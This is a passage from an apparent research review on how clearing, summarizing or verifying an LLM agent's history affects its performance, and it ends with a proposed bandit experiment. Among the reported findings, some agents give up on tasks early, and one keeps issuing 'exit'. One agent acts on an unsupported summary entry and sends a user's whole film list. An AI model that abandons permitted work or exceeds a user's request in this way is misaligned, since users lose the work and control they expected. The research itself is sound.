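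Qwen also did better with a summary after at most nine results. A similar gain in a long conversation therefore does not by itself show that length was the problem, because the summary might have helped just as much at the start.

A better sign of harm from length would be an advantage for the summary over the full history that grows with the number of rounds. Harris and Slivkins' results suggest it would have grown for GPT-4, which became worse at finding the best average as the list got longer. GPT-5-mini made no errors even on their longest lists, so a growing advantage for that model would need a different explanation.

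## Clearing, summarizing or correcting: which part of the change helps

In a bandit task, a summary can keep everything the history reveals about the payoffs. Most tasks have no such summary, and replacing the history in those tasks can make three changes at once. It removes the old text, adds new text, and may correct an error if the writer of the new text checks the facts.

To find out which change matters, an experimenter can compare clearing the history alone, clearing it and adding a summary, and clearing it and adding facts from an exact program. Several studies have each covered part of this comparison.

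### Clearing with and without a summary

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, compared clearing with summarizing on eight tasks. The agents had to get through a maze, do household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld, buy products in a simulated shop called WebShop, make items in a crafting game called TextCraft, and play four puzzle games. The researchers tested four versions of the context:

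- The full history contains every earlier exchange.
- The recent window contains only the latest six exchanges.
- With clearing, the history builds up to twelve exchanges, and the software then deletes all but the latest one.
- With summaries, the software deletes on the same schedule, but the model first summarizes the history, and all its summaries stay in the prompt.

These are the average scores over the eight tasks, out of 100:

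| Model | Full history | Recent window | Summaries | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

All three models did better with summaries than with the full history, but they did at least as well when the software cleared the history and added no summary. Clearing alone raised Qwen's average by 14.5 points, and adding summaries changed it by only −0.1. For GPT-4o-mini, clearing added 6.5 points, and adding summaries then lowered the score by 3.6. Without the clearing-only condition, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the summaries.

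Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of summarizing comes from clearing the history rather than from the text of the summaries. This fits the averages, but the conclusion applies to summaries that small models wrote for themselves, with instructions from a web-research system. Better instructions might have made the summaries more useful, as they did in AppWorld.

Clearing also did better than the recent window, even though the model reads six exchanges on average in both conditions. It always reads six with the window, while with clearing the number cycles between one and eleven. Average length therefore can't explain Qwen's gain of 4.0 points over the window, which is several times its standard error. Llama gained only 0.6 points.

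Qwen's average score fell as the software kept more exchanges after each clearing, from 68.9 with 1 exchange to 67.1 with 3, 62.1 with 6 and 60.7 with 11. But Qwen scored only 62.2 when its context never included more than one earlier exchange. It seems to need both some recent history and regular clearing.

The effect of clearing varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history on ALFWorld (62.0, compared with 54.5 after clearing) and WebShop (45.5, compared with 39.8). Clearing raised its score from 62.0 to 81.0 in the maze and from 52.0 to 81.8 in TextCraft. Those two tasks account for about 94% of its total gain from clearing, and the average gain over the other six is half a point.

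The choice of tasks may also explain why the summaries added so little. In the four puzzle games, each new message shows the whole position, and in Hangman it also lists the letters already guessed, so a summary has almost nothing to preserve. In ALFWorld, where an agent has to remember which places it has already searched, all three models scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher with summaries than with clearing.

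### Attention to the same place in earlier replies

In a version of the second view, Wan and colleagues attribute the benefit of clearing to what they call conversational inertia. Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and in a long conversation they may treat their own earlier replies, even poor ones, as examples to imitate.

To look for such imitation, the researchers measured how strongly each token of a new reply draws on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. If $A_{i,(r,j)}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ of the new reply gives to token $j$ of earlier reply $r$, the measure for a reply of $n$ tokens is

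$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{r}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5} A_{i,(r,j)}.$$

For example, the tenth token of a new reply counts towards $D$ by how much it attends to tokens 5 to 15 of each earlier reply. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a map of the attention weights, so the researchers call it diagonal attention. It grew as the conversation got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable. Clearing reduced diagonal attention by 7%.

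The measure can't show that the model is copying. An agent's replies usually have the same format, a thought followed by an action, so a model might attend to the matching place in an earlier reply just to get the format right, or to avoid repeating its last move. The amounts are also small. In Qwen, diagonal attention averaged 2.1% of all attention, and attention to earlier replies as a whole averaged 9.0%. The diagonal band is 11 tokens wide, so if a typical reply had 50 tokens, attention spread evenly over each reply would also put about 2% in the band. Diagonals are visible in the maps, but these averages aren't enough to tell how much stronger than chance the pattern is.

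Wan and colleagues say they don't claim to have proved a causal link between diagonal attention and poor performance. To try to reduce the pattern directly, they gave a model the same situation with a long and a short history and trained it to prefer the action it had chosen with the short one. The training reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, and Qwen's average score with clearing rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama's score with clearing rose by only 0.6 points, and its score with the full history fell slightly. The training also changes which actions the model prefers, so the better scores may not come from the change in attention.

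A small maze experiment gives better evidence about cause. The researchers placed the agent at the same point each time but varied the four moves recorded in its history. One record showed an efficient path (left, left, up, up), and the other showed back-and-forth moves (right, left, right, left). Both had four moves, so length could hardly explain a difference in scores. All the context methods did worse after the back-and-forth record. With that record, the agent scored 3.1 using the recent window and 32.8 using clearing.

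After six more steps, the window had dropped all four planted moves. By then the agent had presumably filled it with similar moves of its own, so the pattern could continue without the planted ones. Clearing interrupts this pattern because it leaves only one exchange to imitate. In one ALFWorld run, an agent decided its task was impossible and kept issuing "exit" until the software cleared its history.

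The experiment had no neutral record, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the bad moves hurting and how much from the good ones helping.

### More answers, but not many more right ones

In these games a summary usually added nothing, but in web research it affected when the agent stopped. Wan and colleagues tested this on 128 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions take extensive searching to answer. They ran each question twice with the agent Tongyi DeepResearch, and a separate model of similar size wrote the summaries. In two of the versions, the software deleted the entire history every twelve exchanges, leaving nothing in one version and only the summaries in the other.

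With clearing, the agent answered 29.3% of the questions before it reached its step limit, and 56.0% of those early answers were right. With summaries, it answered 63.7% of them early, but only 37.4% of those answers were right. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agent into answering too soon.

The lower accuracy isn't enough to show that. An agent that answers twice as many questions early will also answer harder ones, which lowers its average even if no single answer gets worse. From the published figures, we can work out how many answers were right per 100 questions:

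| | Clearing | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | 29.3 | 63.7 |
| Right early answers | 16.4 | 23.8 |
| Right answers at the step limit | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| All right answers | 25.0 | 27.7 |

The summaries led to 34.4 more early answers, of which 7.4, or about one in five, were right. Answers at the step limit were right only about one time in eight, so stopping early didn't obviously hurt the agent's results. The overall difference of 2.7 points is small enough to be due to chance. When the software also kept the latest six exchanges, summaries made almost no difference to how often the agent answered early (30.8% with them, 30.9% without).

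Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, compared these methods on the same questions, which avoids unequal difficulty. They used a longer limit of 400 turns and selected BrowseComp questions on which every method had to shorten the context. Each cell gives the number of questions answered, then the number answered correctly.

| Model | Questions | Clearing everything | Summary | Latest five turns |
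|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 122 | 51 / 35 | 68 / 35 | 91 / 43 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 73 | 40 / 24 | 72 / 22 | 53 / 23 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 45 | 11 / 9 | 35 / 9 | 42 / 9 |

Tongyi DeepResearch answered 24 more questions with summaries than with clearing, but got the same number right. Clearing is therefore better here for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, though the agent took an average of 341 turns with clearing and 216 with summaries. Keeping the latest five turns did more than a summary to help the agent finish in two of the three models. An agent whose whole history is cleared must start its research again and may run out of turns.

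### Agents that give up

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries made agents built on larger models search longer. With their full history, these agents often gave up or offered a low-confidence answer long before the context window was full. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B on 100 BrowseComp questions with a limit of 100 turns.

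| What the agent read | Right (%) | Gave up, or was wrong and unsure (%) | No answer (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| History without old search results | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| Summary | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |

Wan and colleagues saw the opposite, with summaries more than doubling the share of early answers. The results may differ because of what the summary replaced. Xia and colleagues' clearing removed old search results but left the agent's reasoning, including its remarks about failed attempts, whereas a summary replaced both. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the history was gone in both conditions, so the summary could only add information. If a record of its own failures makes an agent more likely to stop early, both results make sense, although the two studies also used different models and instructions.

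Xia and colleagues also looked at how often an agent's reasoning showed that it was stuck. Among runs of similar length, agents that had been stuck more often were generally more likely to give up. Among runs in which agents had been stuck equally often, they generally gave up more often in the longer ones. Harder questions could produce both patterns, so neither proves that getting stuck or the length of the run caused agents to give up.

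Asking the agent up to twice to continue lowered the share of these failures only from 53.4% to 53.0%, whereas changing the context nearly eliminated them. So the summary's benefit here can't come mainly from prompting the agent to keep going.

But some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the extra searching, since the agent made more than twice as many tool calls with summaries as with its full history. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes clearing and summarizing as ways to give an agent more room to work. In that report, clearing all earlier tool calls raised the model's BrowseComp score to 67.6, about as high as running separate attempts in parallel but with far fewer steps. As with the parallel runs in the search tasks, a higher score can come from more fresh starts rather than from an improvement in the typical decision.

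Removing the agent's own words isn't always necessary, either. *The Complexity Trap* (2025), a study of programming agents, tested a method that hides old tool results but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. The method was as efficient as having a model write summaries.

### Errors in the summaries

To see how summaries mislead agents, Wan and colleagues read the summaries from 15 web-research runs that had failed. Most had more than one problem:

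- Ten stated something uncertain as a fact.
- Nine drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence.
- Seven left out a line of search that had already failed.
- Seven left out an important finding.

In one case, the agent had to identify a television series from details about three of its actors. The summary named the series as *Savannah*, but stated a few sentences later that one of the actors hadn't been identified. In another case, several searches had returned the phrase "Bath UK author" on pages with no verifiable content, and the summary gave Bath as the author's city.

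All 15 runs had failed, so we don't know how common these problems are in successful ones. The summaries may also have been poor because the research was already going badly. Still, premature conclusions in a summary could plausibly lead an agent to answer early, because an agent that reads only the summary can't see how weak the evidence was. This would fit with the effect disappearing when six recent exchanges were kept. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in long-term memory, where software condenses hearsay into a confident statement and agents then act on the confident wording, whatever its source.

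A summary can also keep an agent committed to a wrong idea. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-v3.2 had spent 23 turns trying to identify a rapper. It had considered several wrong names and had just found a promising new clue. The summary preserved the leading wrong candidate, Lil Durk. Clearing everything sent the agent back to a broad search. Only the version that kept the latest turns followed the new clue to the right answer. The best method depended on where the useful facts were in the history.

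### Facts the agent has to look up again

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, tested whether a summary's text matters or whether clearing the history is enough. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten connected jobs. Some jobs had to follow others, and some needed equipment that was in use. The agent could look up most of these facts with a tool, but it learned the rest only when an attempt failed.

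Liu reduced the history to a fifth of its length in two ways. One deleted the oldest turns, and the other replaced them with a list of the facts in them, which a program extracted without using a language model. Both versions had the same token budget. These are the results for a DeepSeek model:

| What the agent read | Jobs completed (%) | Calls to look up facts | Calls to do jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
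| Full history | 80 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Latest turns only | 72 | 55.1 | 16.3 |
| List of facts and latest turns | 83 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

Deleting the history nearly tripled the agent's lookups, while replacing it with a list of facts avoided almost all of that increase. The list left out the agent's earlier reasoning, but the agent did about as well with the list as with the full history, so that reasoning seems to have neither helped nor hurt much on this task.

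Liu then filled part of the list with facts about nonexistent jobs and equipment, without changing its format, position or size. Lookups rose by 57%, but the share of completed jobs didn't change detectably. The content of the summary therefore affected what the agent did, which the completion score alone would not have shown. In a more extreme case, deleting old turns tripled GPT-5.5's lookups from 21.0 to 63.9, while its completion rate went from 80% to 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

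Deletion caused no such increase in ALFWorld, where the agent can see relevant facts again by looking around. That helps reconcile Liu's results with Wan and colleagues' averages. A summary is useful when it keeps facts that the agent needs and can't easily get back, and most of the eight game-like tasks have few such facts.

General advice may work differently from facts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, gave agents short lessons from earlier tasks. On web tasks, agents did worse without the lessons, but replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols often made little difference. A block of text can evidently change an agent's results even if the agent ignores its content. These lessons came from other tasks and were not summaries of the current one, but the finding is a good reason to compare a summary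 with filler text as well as with no summary.

### A wrong total without its working

Correcting an error is harder if the summary has kept the conclusion and dropped the facts behind it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, describes an order for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The right total is $46, but someone told the model that the pens cost $27 in total, so it calculated $55. Software then condenses the conversation into a short note, and a user points out where the mistake is without giving the right answer.

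If the note lists the items and prices, the model can add them up again, but if it gives only the total of $55, no model can recover the right answer. Four of the eight models Kwon tested tended to repeat the wrong total with confidence, but said they didn't know when there was no note. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, usually declined to answer in both cases. But when the software required a number, they gave the old wrong one 72% to 100% of the time.

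Padding the bare total with neutral text didn't help, so the list of items helped because of its content and not its length. The result is partly true by definition, since nobody can recompute a total without the figures. But summaries often keep the conclusion and drop the details, so a wrong conclusion can remain after the evidence against it is gone.

A program can also check a summary before the agent reads it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes a judge that compares each entry with the history and removes those the history doesn't support. In one example, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for, but the summary turned this into an instruction to send the whole list, and the agent then sent every title. Deleting such an entry removes the false instruction, but the method can't restore facts that the summary left out.

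### A verified ledger over 100 turns

Şenol tested the strongest kind of correction, a verified state summary, in his second study. He wrote 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. In every turn, the user reported new events and asked one question, such as what the sum or the largest value was. An exact program computed the right answer.

Later questions in a long dialogue may be harder, so Şenol controlled their difficulty. He used a 12-level scale, based on features such as the number of events in a turn, and first tested each model on single turns to find suitable levels. Each of three models then completed 30 dialogues with the full history, and the same 30 with only the new message and the exact state after the previous turn. The table gives the share of correct answers.

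| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified state, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the full history, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 within twenty turns. Over all 100 turns, it was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the verified state than with the full history. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, the models got only 10% to 14% of answers right after turn 20 with the full history, compared with 82% to 86% with the verified state.

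Şenol calls this a test of a remedy, not of a cause, because the verified state changes several things at once. It also provides correct figures, so the model only has to apply one turn's events to them. With the full history, the difficulty of each question stays fixed, but the work needed to answer it keeps growing. By turn 50, the model has to account for fifty turns of events or rely on its earlier work.

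That alone could produce a steep decline. Suppose a model carries the state forward from turn to turn and has a 90% chance of updating it correctly each time. The chance that the state is still right after 20 turns is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, close to what Şenol measured. This calculation assumes that length does no harm and that the model doesn't tend to imitate its earlier replies. The models may not have worked this way, but a collapse of this size doesn't require a more complicated cause.

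At each turn, Şenol had GPT-4o-mini answer three times from the same full history. Between the first five turns and the last twenty, its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but the similarity of its written reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement among its final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Since so few answers were right, most of the remaining agreement must have been on wrong numbers.

Random misreading would rarely produce the same wrong number several times. Şenol's explanation is that a model with a wrong picture of the state can reason from it coherently and repeatedly, so its replies stay uniform while they fail. The errors then share a source in the context, which could be a wrong total in an earlier reply or an event the model overlooks every time. The wording might also grow more similar partly because the model imitates the format of dozens of earlier replies, which doesn't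 necessarily make the answers wrong. Either way, a monitor that looks for inconsistent or incoherent replies would miss this kind of failure.

The models in this study are well behind today's best. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on even the hardest levels to be useful, so the study is little help in predicting how far a frontier model's accuracy would fall. Unlike in his first study, Şenol didn't test these long dialogues with only the user's messages, so it is unknown how much of the collapse came from the models' own replies.

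## An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study has yet made all the comparisons needed to distinguish the four views. The closest attempts, by Şenol and by JafariRaviz and colleagues, each changed several things at once. The experiment proposed here would make all these comparisons on one simple task. Nobody has reported running it, so this section can only offer predictions.

### Five buttons and a saved game

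The experiment uses the 100-round, five-button problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave to GPT-4, in which a correct summary loses no evidence about the payoffs. The model plays the first 50 rounds in an ordinary chat and gives a short reason for each press. A program then saves the game, and the model plays the last 50 rounds several times from that point, each time after reading a different version of the first 50.

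A run succeeds if the model presses the best button at least once in the last 50 rounds. That standard is easy to meet, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues found total reward too noisy to separate good players from bad ones with 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a more recent study of the same kind of task, also reports this success measure. A player who pressed buttons at random would almost always succeed, so the experimenter should also report how evenly the model spreads its presses.

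The experimenter should choose a measure of bias before seeing any results, because someone who tried several afterwards could easily find one that differed between conditions by chance. One option is how strongly the model favours the button it pressed most in the first 50 rounds. At the saved point, the experimenter asks the model for its next press 20 times, without carrying any of them out, and records how often it picks that button. The bias is this percentage minus the percentage of the time that Thompson sampling would pick the same button. If the model picks it 90% of the time and Thompson sampling would pick it 60% of the time, the bias is 30 percentage points. A model might instead favour whichever button paid last, as in Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, and that would need a different measure.

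### Seven versions of the first 50 rounds

| Condition | What the model reads about rounds 1 to 50 |
|---|---|
| Full history | Every result and every reply |
| Full history with the summary added | The same, followed by the summary |
| Summary alone | The number of presses and average payoff of each button, as the model itself wrote them down |
| Summary plus neutral text | Unrelated text up to the length of the full history, then the summary |
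| Clearing | Nothing |
| Replies neutralized | Every result, with neutral text of equal length in place of each reply |
| Verified state | The number of presses and average payoff of each button, computed by a program |

Every condition keeps the rounds from 51 onwards word for word. The results have to include which button gave the reward, so neutralizing the replies removes the model's reasons but leaves a record of its presses.

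Seven conditions make 21 pairs, but in most pairs the two conditions differ in several ways at once. The next table gives the six most useful pairs that don't involve clearing. For each view, it shows how the second condition should score compared with the first if that view were the full explanation.

| Pair | What changes | Length does the harm | Own replies mislead | The bias is in the model | The full history helps |
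|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, then summary alone | Length, replies, layout and any mistakes in the summary | Better | Better | Same | Worse |
| Full history, then full history with the summary added | The facts also appear in sorted form | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Summary alone, then summary plus neutral text | Length | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
| Full history, then summary plus neutral text | Replies, layout and any mistakes in the summary | Same | Better | Same | Worse |
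| Full history, then replies neutralized | Content of the replies | Same | Better | Same | Worse, if the reasons were useful |
| Summary alone, then verified state | Who wrote the summary | Same | Better, if the model's summary repeats its old judgement | Same | Better, if the model's summary lost facts |

None of the views predicts a gain from adding the summary to the full history. Such a gain would mean the model had trouble organizing the facts, as the agents in Park and colleagues' maps seem to have had.

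Clearing the history is harder to interpret. Comparing it with the summary alone shows what the facts in the summary add. If the full history helps, clearing should do worse, because the model has to learn everything again. But if the model always commits too early, clearing might do better, because it gives the model a second chance to settle on the right button. That gain would come from starting again rather than from a shorter text, as with the separate short runs in the search tasks.

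### Replaying from the same point

Having the model play a separate game from round 1 in each condition would be closer to real use, but the games would soon differ in their payoffs and choices as well as in what the model read. It would also be impossible to tell from a final score which summary had made the model's decisions worse.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this problem in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. They went back to 197 points where a summary had replaced an agent's history, restored the apps it was using, and let it finish the task nine times with the summary and nine times without. They allowed no later summaries, so each comparison tested only one summary. Of the 67 summaries from runs that had originally failed, 43 made no difference to the success rate. Of the 130 from runs that had succeeded,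 27 lowered it. Some of those 27 may be noise, because two identical contexts that each succeed half the time would differ by about 19 percentage points on average over nine attempts. Still, judging summaries only by how the run ended would often mean blaming harmless ones and overlooking some that did damage.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent's environment can have hidden state, so restarting a run exactly may require a snapshot of the environment and its random seeds as well as the saved transcript. An exact restart is easy in the button task because the program can draw all the payoffs in advance. The first press of the blue button after round 50 then gives the same payoff in every condition, and so does the second.

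The model's own randomness is harder to control. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models running on a provider's servers can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's tool therefore includes a "null intervention", which repeats a decision without changing anything. In the button experiment, this would mean running the model on the full history twice. If the two runs disagree in 15% of games, randomness alone could explain a similar rate of disagreement between the full history and the summary.

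Li and colleagues also point out that replaying a conversation doesn't account for how a real user might have responded to different replies from the model. That isn't a problem here, because the program that pays out doesn't react to what the model writes.

A replay from round 50 can show whether the history sustains a commitment, but not whether it created one. Every saved game comes from a model that read its full history, and models in this task often commit within ten rounds. Saving the game at round 10 as well would help, as would a smaller set of games that use summaries from the start. The experimenter should also include games in which the model was doing well, since a sample of failures would tend to improve under any condition.

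### Who writes the summary, and what it may say

The model under test should write the summary, because many real systems work this way. It should write only one summary per saved game, so that the three conditions with a summary use the same text. A stronger model might write a better summary, but the result would then depend on both models.

The instructions should ask only for the results. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* surveyed 29 sets of instructions for summarizing an agent's history and found that 21 asked for decisions or next steps. In summaries written with one widely used set, 67.7% of the to-do items had no source in what the agent had seen or in the previous summary. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. The study doesn't give the same figure for successful runs, where agents presumably also follow their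 summaries, so it doesn't show how often such entries do harm. It does show that agents can follow a summary as a set of instructions, so in the button task, an entry such as "keep pressing blue" could preserve a commitment, and "try the neglected buttons" could break one.

To test the effect of advice separately, the experimenter could add the same sentence, such as "Two buttons have had fewer than five presses", to both the summary and the full history. If the sentence helps equally in both, that gain comes from the advice and not from replacing the history.

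A program should then compare the numbers in each summary with the true ones and check that no button is missing. The main analysis should keep every game, even if its summary fails these checks, because the failures may come from the most confusing games, and dropping them would make summaries look better than they are. A second analysis should include only the games whose summaries were correct.

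### Three lengths with the same evidence

The experiment should use histories of about 2,000, 30,000 and 300,000 tokens. The extra length should not come from playing more rounds, because the model would then also have far more evidence about the buttons. At 40 tokens per round, it would have seen 50 rounds in the shortest history and 7,500 in the longest.

A better design keeps the same 50 rounds and inserts unrelated text between them, about 560 tokens per round for the middle length and 5,960 for the longest. The model's replies stay the same, so any change in its later choices comes from the added text. But real agents write much of their own history, so a history lengthened this way contains less of the model's own writing than usual.

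Neutral text placed before the summary only makes the context longer, while neutral text placed between the summary and the new question also moves them apart. Du and colleagues found that both length and distance can hurt small models, so the experimenter should pick one position for the main test and could try the other at 30,000 tokens.

### How many saved games

Each saved game produces one result per condition, either a success or a failure. McNemar's test compares these paired results. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only pairs with one success and one failure carry information about which condition is better.

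The number of games needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of games in which the two conditions disagree, and $d$ is the difference in success rates the experimenter wants to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

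Suppose the conditions disagree in 29% of games, and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 10 points. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.5385 + 0.84 \times 0.5292)^2}{0.01} \approx 225.$$

Of 225 games, the model would win about 44 with the summary alone but not with the full history, and about 21 with the full history but not with the summary alone. A slightly different formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives 220 games instead of 225.

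A $p$ of 0.29 is realistic, because 26% of the success-or-failure results changed when Li and colleagues replaced old replies with one word. But the net gain was only 5.6 points, and detecting an effect that small would take about 640 games.

The number of games needed depends heavily on $p$, the share of games in which the conditions disagree. Detecting the same 10-point difference takes 92 games if $p$ is 12% and 390 if it is 50%. Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so it makes sense to start with a small batch and count the disagreements. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a way to adjust the sample size during a study while keeping the planned difference fixed. The experimenter can count the disagreements without looking at which condition won, so they can't stop early on the basis of good results.

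Testing many conditions raises the required $n$ further. The six pairs in the table and the comparison with clearing, at three lengths each, make 21 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be about two in three. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 21 tests, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.04, and $n$ rises from 225 to 433.

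Naming a few main comparisons in advance reduces the sample size needed. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, similarly tests its hypotheses only on whole categories and reports smaller groups with confidence intervals but no test. The two best comparisons to name here are summary alone against summary plus neutral text, and full history against neutralized replies, both at 30,000 tokens. With only those two tests, $n$ is 273.

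These numbers assume one saved point per game. Points from the same game tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than a point from a new game would. To account for this, Kotawala multiplies the sample size by $1 + (m - 1)r$, where $m$ is the number of points per game and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With five points per game and a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need 405 saved points from 81 games, instead of 225 points from 225 games.

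The choice of test also matters when few pairs disagree. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-*p* version of McNemar's test. It misses fewer real differences than the traditional exact version, which is overly conservative, and its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5% in all 9,595 of their scenarios.

Running the last 50 rounds of 225 games under seven conditions, plus a repeat of the full history, takes 90,000 requests per model at each history length. That is manageable for short histories, but at 300,000 tokens a single condition would require the model to read about 3.4 billion tokens. An experimenter with a limited budget could test only the full history, the summary alone and the summary plus neutral text at that length.

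### Four patterns of results

The success rates below are invented. They show, in per cent, what four clear outcomes might look like at 30,000 tokens, leaving out clearing.

| Pattern | Full history | Full history with summary | Summary alone | Summary plus neutral text | Replies neutralized | Verified state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding removes the gain | 50 | 50 | 62 | 50 | 50 | 62 |
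| Padding leaves the gain | 50 | 50 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| The summary does worse | 50 | 50 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| No change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If neutral text removes the whole gain, length caused the harm. The gain should then be small at 2,000 tokens and larger at 300,000. If it is just as large at 2,000, the neutral text itself probably did some harm, perhaps because it was out of place in a game about buttons.

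In the second pattern, the gain remains after padding, and neutralizing the replies also produces it, so the content of the replies is the best explanation. Both results are necessary for this conclusion. If neutralizing the replies had no effect, but adding the summary to the full history raised the score to 62, the gain would come from seeing the facts sorted. Comparing only the full history with the summary alone would show the same 12-point gain in all these cases.

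If the model does worse with its summary than with the full history, but does as well with the verified state, it needed only a correct record, and the fault lies in how it wrote the summary. The summary's worse result, on its own, doesn't establish the fourth view. The stronger claim that models need the original history would require the model to do worse with the verified state too. The model would then have to be getting something from the transcript other than evidence about the payoffs, such as a plan in its earlier replies.

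A result of no change would be the hardest to interpret. With 225 games and $p = 0.29$, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +7 points, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate gain or loss. To show that any difference is smaller than 5 points, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which passes if the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between −5 and +5. An 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero takes 994 games. The formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives 718, but the interval can miss on either side, so 718 games give only about a 60% chance.

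An average effect of zero, even if measured precisely, can result from two effects that cancel. Suppose the two runs with the full history disagree in 15% of games, while the full history and the summary disagree in 29%, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The summary then changes many results in both directions. If the verified state does better than the model's own summary, lost facts or a repeated commitment in that summary may have cancelled the benefit of removing the history.

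An unchanged success rate would not be enough to support the third view. It also predicts that the bias towards the favourite button will already be present at 2,000 tokens and will be about the same in every condition that keeps the evidence, including the verified state. If the bias shrinks under the summary while the success rate stays at 50%, the history was affecting the model's choices, but replacing it did not reduce the bias enough to bring the model back to the best button.
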